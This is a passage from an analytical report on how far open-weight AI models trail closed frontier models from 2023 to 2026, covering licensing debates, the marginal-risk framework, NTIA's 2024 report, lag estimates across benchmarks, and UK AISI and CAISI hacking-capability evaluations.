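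The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitation structured its answer just as ChatGPT had, but its content was entirely wrong. Crowd workers with no expertise and little time missed such errors. GPT-4, also used as a judge, showed the same pattern, which undercuts the claim that Vicuna had reached parity as well.

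Gudibande and colleagues explained the results by arguing that a base model acquires its knowledge from an enormous amount of text, while fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much data mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. A larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data. They had tried only simple ways of collecting and using ChatGPT's answers and acknowledged that others might work better, a qualification that matters in later disputes over distillation.

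The study is evidence against Sernau's claim that $100 could buy parity, but it does not show that open models would stay far behind. It also concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy the rest of a proprietary model's abilities. The lag therefore depended on whether anyone who could afford to train a strong base model would release it openly. Meta released Llama 2 two months later.

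### Who licences would protect

Sernau's memo also supplied an argument about motives. If Google and OpenAI had no natural moat, they might ask the government for one. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, a blog post from the week after Altman proposed licences to the Senate, makes this accusation. It argues that large companies often welcome regulation once smaller rivals threaten them, because they can afford compliance and the rivals cannot. Mark Zuckerberg had told some of the same senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight. The post also quotes Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who said that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Delangue had an interest too, since his company's business is hosting open models.

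A licence could protect OpenAI only from companies that needed one. A university group spending $300 on Vicuna would not have needed one, because OpenAI wanted to exempt projects below a high threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of about $100 million in computing. If Sernau had been right that such groups could match ChatGPT, the licence would not have protected any company from them. The charge that licensing would protect the leading companies is stronger in the case of Meta, or a well-funded newcomer such as Mistral AI, which would have had to satisfy a regulator whose standards those leaders had helped to write. Anderljung and colleagues had warned of this. Their plan to lower the threshold over time would also have brought smaller developers under the rules.

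Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the industry's version to a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023 (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He argued that licences would produce rules for "incumbent behemoths" to exploit at the expense of start-ups. He also argued that limits on open-source AI would make software less secure, because many outsiders find flaws that one company misses. The limits would also leave a few corporations to decide how AI developed, and would shut academics, who cannot afford to train large models, out of research. He added that slowing American AI would help China.

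The argument about research is the best supported. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Safety filters also block some legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior that include insults. But the paper adds that some studies need more than the weights. For example, tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

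They are more guarded than Casado about competition. Open models help companies that build products on top of them, but don't change the fact that only a few firms sell the chips. Training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, which was still too expensive for most people to train their own.

Casado's argument about security is weaker because he treats weights like source code. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading source code, but not by reading billions of weights. He answered this objection by stating that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. They had not, and seven months later NTIA was still recommending that the government support research into explaining how models work. As for China, publishing weights gives them to Chinese developers as well as American ones. Casado did not estimate how soon open models would catch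 up, and most of his case does not depend on whether the lag was three months or three years.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to settle part of this dispute case by case. Their question is how much risk an open model adds to what exists without it, which they call its marginal risk. An earlier Stanford policy brief had introduced the idea, and, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, the comparison can be with closed models or with older technology. The test has six steps. One of the examples they worked through concerns criminals who use AI to find flaws in software:

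1. **Identify the threat.** Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams use a model to search programs for flaws they can attack.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have free tools that do this, some of which bombard a program with faulty input until it breaks. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations layer their protections, run the same search tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
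4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded at this with an open model. A closed model's developer can monitor its users, but may struggle to tell a criminal from a security tester, since both ask for the same thing.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Defenders can use language models too, and have better access to their own systems. Researchers had already used them to extend a popular tool for testing open-source software.
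6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will go on having better tools than attackers, that they will invest in using them, and that better models will not tip the balance towards attack.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop or phone, and there were already many victims. When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, only one covered every step fully. The other six could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models added to it.

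As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

Its results also depend on the lag. In the first section's invented example, the open model Birch scores 70 in April of year two and the closed model Alder scores 82. A third company that published another model scoring 70 would add almost nothing. If Alder's developer published its weights that day, everyone would gain whatever abilities lie between 70 and 82, including any that are dangerous. So the argument that an open model adds little risk works only when an equally capable model is already available to the same people without safeguards.

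One problem is that six releases, each scoring two points more than the last, would raise the best public score from 70 to 82, though each could seem like a small addition to the one before. Another is that the first and last assumptions in the sixth step depend on time. Defenders have better tools than attackers as long as the best models are closed and defenders get to use them first. When the lag shrinks, defenders have repaired fewer flaws by the time the same open model is released, so its marginal risk is higher.

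More recent advice still uses the comparison. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only matches capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get, while one that surpasses the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. The framework also cautions that comparing models on release day is not enough, because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections.

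### What the US government concluded in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on open models whose weights might serve dangerous purposes. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The report adopts the marginal-risk test and counts a future model's risk as marginal only if it exceeds that of models whose weights are already public, so the result depends directly on how far open models lag the frontier. NTIA warned against taking this as permission to release an unsafe model merely because an equally unsafe one exists.

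NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and either leaving them alone or promoting them. Restrictions might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states. They would also slow safety research, could drive investment abroad, might violate constitutional protection of speech, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. Its 30 July fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) limited the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

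Monitoring included measuring the lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Government could test closed models to see which capabilities were coming, and would have to act before they appeared in open models. The agency expected the runway to last "months or years" and gave no narrower estimate.

An appendix uses the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon to illustrate how the government might decide when to act. Officials would track how much training a person still needed and how hard the materials were to buy. If a model let someone with a master's degree build the weapon with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the options would be to restrict the weights or to control the materials. If only people with doctorates could build it, the suggested response would be to control only the materials.

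NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacities the plan required. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might come too late, after someone had already built or released a model with the dangerous ability. The definition in the president's order was also becoming outdated. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but by July 2024 the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was beating the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests.

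The report took nine months to produce. By most later measurements, an open-weight model would have matched the best closed model of October 2023 within about nine months.

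## How far behind open-weight models have been, 2023 to 2026

NTIA expected open-weight models to trail by "months or years," a range wide enough to support almost any policy. Later estimates of the lag in general ability are narrower, from about two months to about a year, and most of those from 2025 and 2026 are between two and eight months. Much of the spread comes from researchers using different tests and counting in different ways.

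### The published estimates

Epoch AI concluded, in a study TIME reported on in November 2024, that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed one. It had gathered hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on training compute and on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

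TIME added that the gap could shrink further if Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 4. Meta did so in April 2025, but DeepSeek had already narrowed the gap. On ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, the stronger Llama 4 model scored 133.13, the same as DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 had reached 139.86 in January 2025.

ECI has no natural unit, so a point is easiest to understand as a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's tables list the two models at exactly 130 and 150.

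In October 2025 Epoch AI used ECI to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months and about 7 points since January 2023. These averages combine the long wait for an open equivalent of GPT-4 with the much faster catch-up of early 2025, so they describe neither period well.

The estimate of four months and 8 points for early 2026 comes from Epoch AI, which published it on 29 May. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the number of days since that date, and the four-month estimate is the average of these daily lags. The 90% confidence interval for the average score gap was 7 to 11 points.

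To test whether a closed model was significantly better than an open-weight one, the analysts repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score from each sample. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, they treated it as having caught up. This rule favors open-weight models, because one that loses in 95% of the samples still counts as having caught up. When the analysts instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew from four months to six.

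On 1 January the best closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 7.7 points higher than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2. By 28 May the leaders were GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and the gap was almost the same. In between, it fell to 6 points when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in late January, and rose to 9.5 when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in early March.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures the lag as the number of months before an open model matched or passed each leading closed model. The lag was four months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, using eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, multilingual ability and reasoning. It was eight months on data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half of the time. The report describes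 the eight-month figure as an upper bound.

The most recent measurement of the lag is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests in its Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes old and new models hard to compare.

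| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on this index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Amazon Ergo scored 323. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed the best Chinese one by almost three months. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese language models trailed the best American ones by at least two or three years. By Raschka's count, the strongest Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the strongest closed model in the world.

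Other estimates fall within the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart from mid-2026, tracks 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and puts the recent lag at roughly 2 to 3.5 months. *Prediction*, by the AI vendor Doubleword, averages the lag across 18 Artificial Analysis measures and puts it at just under five months. The newsletter Interconnects puts it at about six months. Its writer, a self-described advocate of open models, thinks people overstate how fast those models are catching up.

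In August 2025 Epoch AI measured a different delay and found that it takes a year or less for a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card to match the performance of earlier frontier models.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B was both 16 months and 71 days behind

Epoch AI's lag of 16 months and Raschka's of 71 days are both correct for the same model, because they count from different OpenAI releases. Epoch AI counts the 497 days from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, while Raschka counts from GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. Both count to 23 July 2024, when Meta published the model's weights.

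Behind the two figures are two ways of counting. An analyst can pick a closed model and wait to see how long its level goes unmatched, or can pick an open-weight model and look back to see how old the closed model it has equalled is. In symbols, let *s* be the score of a closed model released on date *t*. Counting forward gives

lag = (first date on which an open-weight model scores at least *s*) − *t*.

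If *u* is the date on which an open-weight model with score *v* comes out, counting back gives

lag = *u* − (first date on which a closed model scored at least *v*).

The two differ because open and closed models improve in jumps rather than smoothly. GPT-4 scored 125.96 on ECI, far above any open-weight model at the time. The best open-weight model that summer, Llama 2 70B, scored 113.14. Closed models then improved slowly, and fifteen months after GPT-4 the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only four points higher. Llama 3.1 405B, at 129.05, therefore passed GPT-4 and came close to the newest closed models in a single release. The lag was 16 months at GPT-4's level and just over two months at a level three points higher.

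The shorter figure assumes that Llama 3.1 405B equalled GPT-4o, and independent results suggest that it did, or nearly. Fortune (2024) reported that October that the investment firm Air Street, in its annual report on the state of AI, had found that Llama matched or narrowly beat GPT-4o on some benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured 51% for Llama and 49% for GPT-4o, with an error of about three points on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before Llama, scored 56%.

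The lag in days is sensitive to small differences in score, though. In the ECI edition of October 2025, GPT-4o led Llama by 0.37 points. If Llama had scored half a point more, the first closed model ahead of it would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would have been 33 days.

The longer figure is more reliable, though it also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. OpenAI's June 2023 update scored about four points lower on ECI than the original March version. Llama 3 70B beat the June version in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4 first appeared, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came close to the March version two months later. Open-weight models therefore took between 13 and 16 months to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found a lag of more than a year, using WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data.

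The forward count is usually more useful for governance because it measures the preparation window, which lasted more than a year for GPT-4. Counting back is a quick way to estimate the current lag, since the forward count for a new closed model can't be known until an open model matches it.

A forward average can come out too short if it includes only closed models that open ones have already caught, because it leaves out the slowest cases. AISI's analysts marked several leading closed models as still unmatched in the third quarter of 2025.

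### One lag worked through

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it has an ECI score of 151.60 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. That is higher than the best closed score in early October 2025, which was GPT-5 Pro's 150.21. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.45. It came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days (about five months) before Kimi.

On 20 April the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the gap rose to 7.8 points. The lag rose by three days over the same period, because it grows by one day for every day without a better open-weight model. By 28 May it had reached 191 days.

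Kimi's score is an estimate, and its confidence interval runs from 148.44 to 159.28. Repeating the calculation at both ends gives very different lags:

| Kimi K2.6's score | First closed model to pass that score | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 148.44 (low end) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025, at the latest | at least 256 days |
| 151.60 (best estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
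| 159.28 (high end) | none yet | none |

At the high end of the estimate, Kimi would have been the best public model for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly surpassed it. At the low end, it would have been more than eight months behind the frontier.

This exaggerates the uncertainty, because it changes Kimi's score and holds every other model's fixed. The errors are correlated. Epoch AI fits all the scores together from overlapping benchmarks, and a set of benchmarks that favors recent models will raise Gemini 3 Pro's score along with Kimi's. Gemini's interval runs from 150.79 to 161.36. If both models are at the low ends of their intervals, Gemini leads by 2.4 points, and if both are at the high ends, it leads by 2.1. GPT-5 stays below Kimi in both cases. If the errors moved together like this, the lag would remain about 153 days.

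They do not move perfectly in step, so the real uncertainty lies somewhere between a few days and the full range in the table. Epoch AI's resampling handles this by comparing each pair of models within the same random sample. However, its 5% rule can make the lag look shorter when an open-weight model has few benchmark results, because the model's score is then unstable and more likely to beat a better closed model's in one sample out of twenty.

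The table also leaves out some important models. ECI requires a minimum number of public benchmark results, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, published four days after Kimi K2.6, had no score when the table appeared. The table also excludes models that the leading companies have not released, as Epoch AI notes.

### How much the choice of test matters

Estimates of how far DeepSeek-V3, published on 26 December 2024, lagged behind closed models range from 105 days to 9.8 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index to match it with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, which gives the 9.8-month lag, the longest in the chart. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and found V3 level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5, which puts it about seven and a half months behind. On ECI, the first closed models ahead of V3 were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September, which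 gives the 105-day lag.

The order changes for DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 series had begun to do the previous autumn. On ECI it scored 3.9 points above o1-preview, and the earliest closed model to score higher was the full version of o1, then just over a month old. Raschka's 130 days are counted from the release of o1-preview, so on the Progress Index R1 did no more than match that model. The WeirdML comparison also places R1 four months after o1-preview, and finds that it had still not fully caught up.

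Tests also rank closed models differently, which changes the date from which the lag is measured. The smallest lag in the Artificial Analysis chart is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. On ECI, Sonnet 4.6 never led, because Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher three months earlier. An open-weight model that equalled Sonnet 4.6 on ECI in late April would have been about five months behind.

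The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka's table gives the lag on the day each model came out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights became public, and 93 days behind on 3 December, though no better closed or open-weight model had changed the comparison. If open-weight developers set a new record every 120 days and are 65 days behind each time, the lag grows from 65 days to 185 before the next release and averages 125. Epoch AI's daily average includes this waiting time, so it should be longer than a lag measured at release, other things being equal.

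This partly explains why a four-month lag and an 8-point score gap seem inconsistent. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, about one point a month, a four-month lag should produce a gap of only 4 points. The generous 5% rule accounts for some of the mismatch, and the strict six-month figure comes closer. Closed models also advance in jumps, which can widen the score gap without lengthening the lag, because the lag starts when a closed model passes the open model's score, no matter by how much.

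For the first half of 2026, six months is a better single estimate of the lag than four. The four-month figure is narrower, estimating only how recent a closed model the best open model might plausibly match.

### Before and after DeepSeek-R1

ECI scores models on a single scale, so the lag can be compared from one closed model to the next. The table lists several closed models that led the index when they were released, their scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, and the number of days until an open-weight model scored higher.

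| Closed model | Available from | Score | Open-weight model that passed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 497 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 189 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.97 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.83 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 25 July 2025 | 220 |
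| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 145.07 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 25 July 2025 | 122 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.27 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | none by 28 May 2026 | more than 191 |

The lag fell from over sixteen months to about four by the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and has since ranged from four to more than nine. Small differences between rows mean little because the scores are uncertain. For instance, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short of GPT-5 thirteen days before Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5. But the drop before January 2025 is too large for that uncertainty to explain.

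The table also includes Alibaba's Qwen models. In September 2024 Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.40, slightly above both Llama 3.1 405B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Qwen3, released in April 2025, matched DeepSeek-R1, which had come out three months earlier. The July update of Qwen3 passed o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and came within 1.5 points of o3. Kimi K2 Thinking scored no higher that November, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly higher in December. Alibaba has offered some of its strongest Qwen models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, so they do not count towards the open-weight record.

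Analysts agree that the gap narrowed until January 2025 but disagree about what happened next. UK AISI found that it had narrowed for a year and a half before then, and that the later trend depended on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has been larger since. The lag was four to six months on the study's nine public benchmarks and longer on its private ones. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the rise may reflect the change of period, since the first figure covered nearly three years and the second only five months.

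Other measurements show no widening. The lag at release that Raschka measured fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although three releases are a small sample. Doubleword found that the average lag had stayed flat throughout, but the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately.

Doubleword's title also forecast that someone would release a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on that day.

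Most of this evidence fits a lag that was over a year at GPT-4's level, fell to about four months around DeepSeek-R1, and has since stayed roughly level or widened slightly. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues expected other developers to reproduce a model offered by API within one to two years. That was a good forecast for GPT-4, which an open-weight model matched after about 16 months, but it was too long for every later closed model in the ECI table that an open-weight model has passed. The longest of those later lags was a little over nine months.

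## Whether the lag is longer on private tests and dangerous capabilities

Estimates of the general lag rest partly on public benchmarks. A developer can train a model on the benchmark questions, either deliberately or because copies of them appear in text collected from the web. The model then scores well without being equally good at new problems. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. The lag in the abilities that worry governments most, chiefly hacking and help with biological weapons, might also be longer or shorter than the average.

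The lag measured on private tests is longer, at roughly eight months. Most estimates of the lag on hacking for models released in 2026 fall between four and seven months, which is shorter than in 2025 and not clearly longer than the general lag. The institutes that measure the other lags have not given a figure for biology.

### Public and private benchmarks

The 17-benchmark study that found the gap growing since DeepSeek-R1 used nine public tests and eight private ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests, compared with four to six on the public ones. The two groups contain different tests, but the gap grew in both.

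For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, so each of those benchmarks gives a measurement of 4.3 months. The study has about 110 such measurements.

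The researchers dated each gap to the open model's release, so that gaps still open would not bias the latest figures. But when an open model passes several score levels at once, this method also counts the old gaps it closes, at their full length. In January 2026, for example, Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month measurement on one test, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. The eight-to-ten-month figure is therefore not directly comparable with a lag measured only at a new model's best score.

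The researchers pointed out several weaknesses, most of which would make the lag on private tests look too long. People who run private tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they use other hosting firms that promise not to keep the data. Those firms sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to detect. The first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run, and testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky. Some of the private tests had also leaked slightly, which would help closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and testing through APIs had exposed some questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests.

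Another problem is that several of the public benchmarks depend on scores that developers reported themselves. The researchers also let an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make most of the decisions about which measurements to keep. They overruled it several times, always to add a measurement it had rejected.

The same researchers run WeirdML, one of the eight private tests, so its results cannot independently confirm their findings. Their earlier article, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, reported that no open model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML eleven months after o1-preview was released. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly matched DeepSeek's models but not surpassed them. But on ECI, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 had already passed o1. WeirdML had only 19 tasks at the time, and the researchers called their conclusions tentative.

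### The American government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, tests Chinese models on servers it controls, which removes the doubt about hosting firms.

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The evaluation did not convert this gap into a lag in months. The announcement was openly political. It quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to assess the capabilities of "adversary"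 systems.

In the second evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, at about the level of GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

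*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

In this formula, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

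The individual scores show where the eight months come from:

| Test | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | no | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly not | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | yes | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | yes | 79% | 74% | −5 |
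| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | yes | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | yes | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| Three mathematics competitions | yes | 92–95% | 96–97% | +1 to +5 |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was far behind on both tests that DeepSeek could not have seen in full. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose tests after seeing V4 Pro do badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

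Secrecy does not explain the whole pattern, and a test's difficulty and the kind of task may matter as much. Several of the public tests leave little room for improvement. When every model scores above 90% on competition mathematics, a better model can score only slightly higher. V4 Pro trailed by 14 points on the hacking puzzles even though they are public, but that score is an estimate from a subset of the puzzles. All three reasoning tests in the 17-benchmark study were private, so the effect of secrecy there is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of task.

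The measured lag also depends on how the tests were weighted. The five fields (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) counted equally, and the current results for hacking and abstract reasoning came from a single test each, so two tests on which V4 Pro did poorly carried about two-fifths of the weight. When CAISI examined GLM-5.2 two months later, its tests no longer included ARC-AGI-2, and the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2.

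GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern as V4 Pro on private software tasks. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's mission gives it a reason to emphasise American leadership, but the results in its 2026 reports do not seem skewed. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and its finding on GLM-5.2's hacking ability agreed with AISI's.

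### Hacking: the British tests of July 2026

AISI had tracked the hacking ability of closed models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first comparison with open-weight models. It tested the two open-weight models that were candidates for the strongest at hacking when they were released, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

The first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, which AISI had graded by the experience a person would need. Eighteen could be done by a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 required one to three years of experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

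GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and it did so at all four levels of difficulty. The top level had only eight tasks, so the comparison there is coarse. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran the full set with twenty times the token allowance, each open model still matched the same closed models.

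The second part used simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2.

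From these results AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, the harder test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was at least seven months. The 2025 figures come from internal evaluations, so outsiders cannot check how similar the two comparisons are.

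The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the simulated network | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task, GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, DeepSeek V4-Pro against Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The prices per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed.

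AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tuned its set-up to get the best out of them. The simulated networks had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI regarded the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

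In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both were newer than the models that GLM-5.2 had matched, and AISI counted them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. AISI said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps, which was the most important limit of those results.

### Kimi K3 and the wide gap in exploits

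Kimi K3 was the first strong test of that question. UK AISI and CAISI examined it together before Moonshot AI published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, with an update in August.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it completes, and the last stage gives an attacker control of the program under attack.

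| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the last stage | none | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

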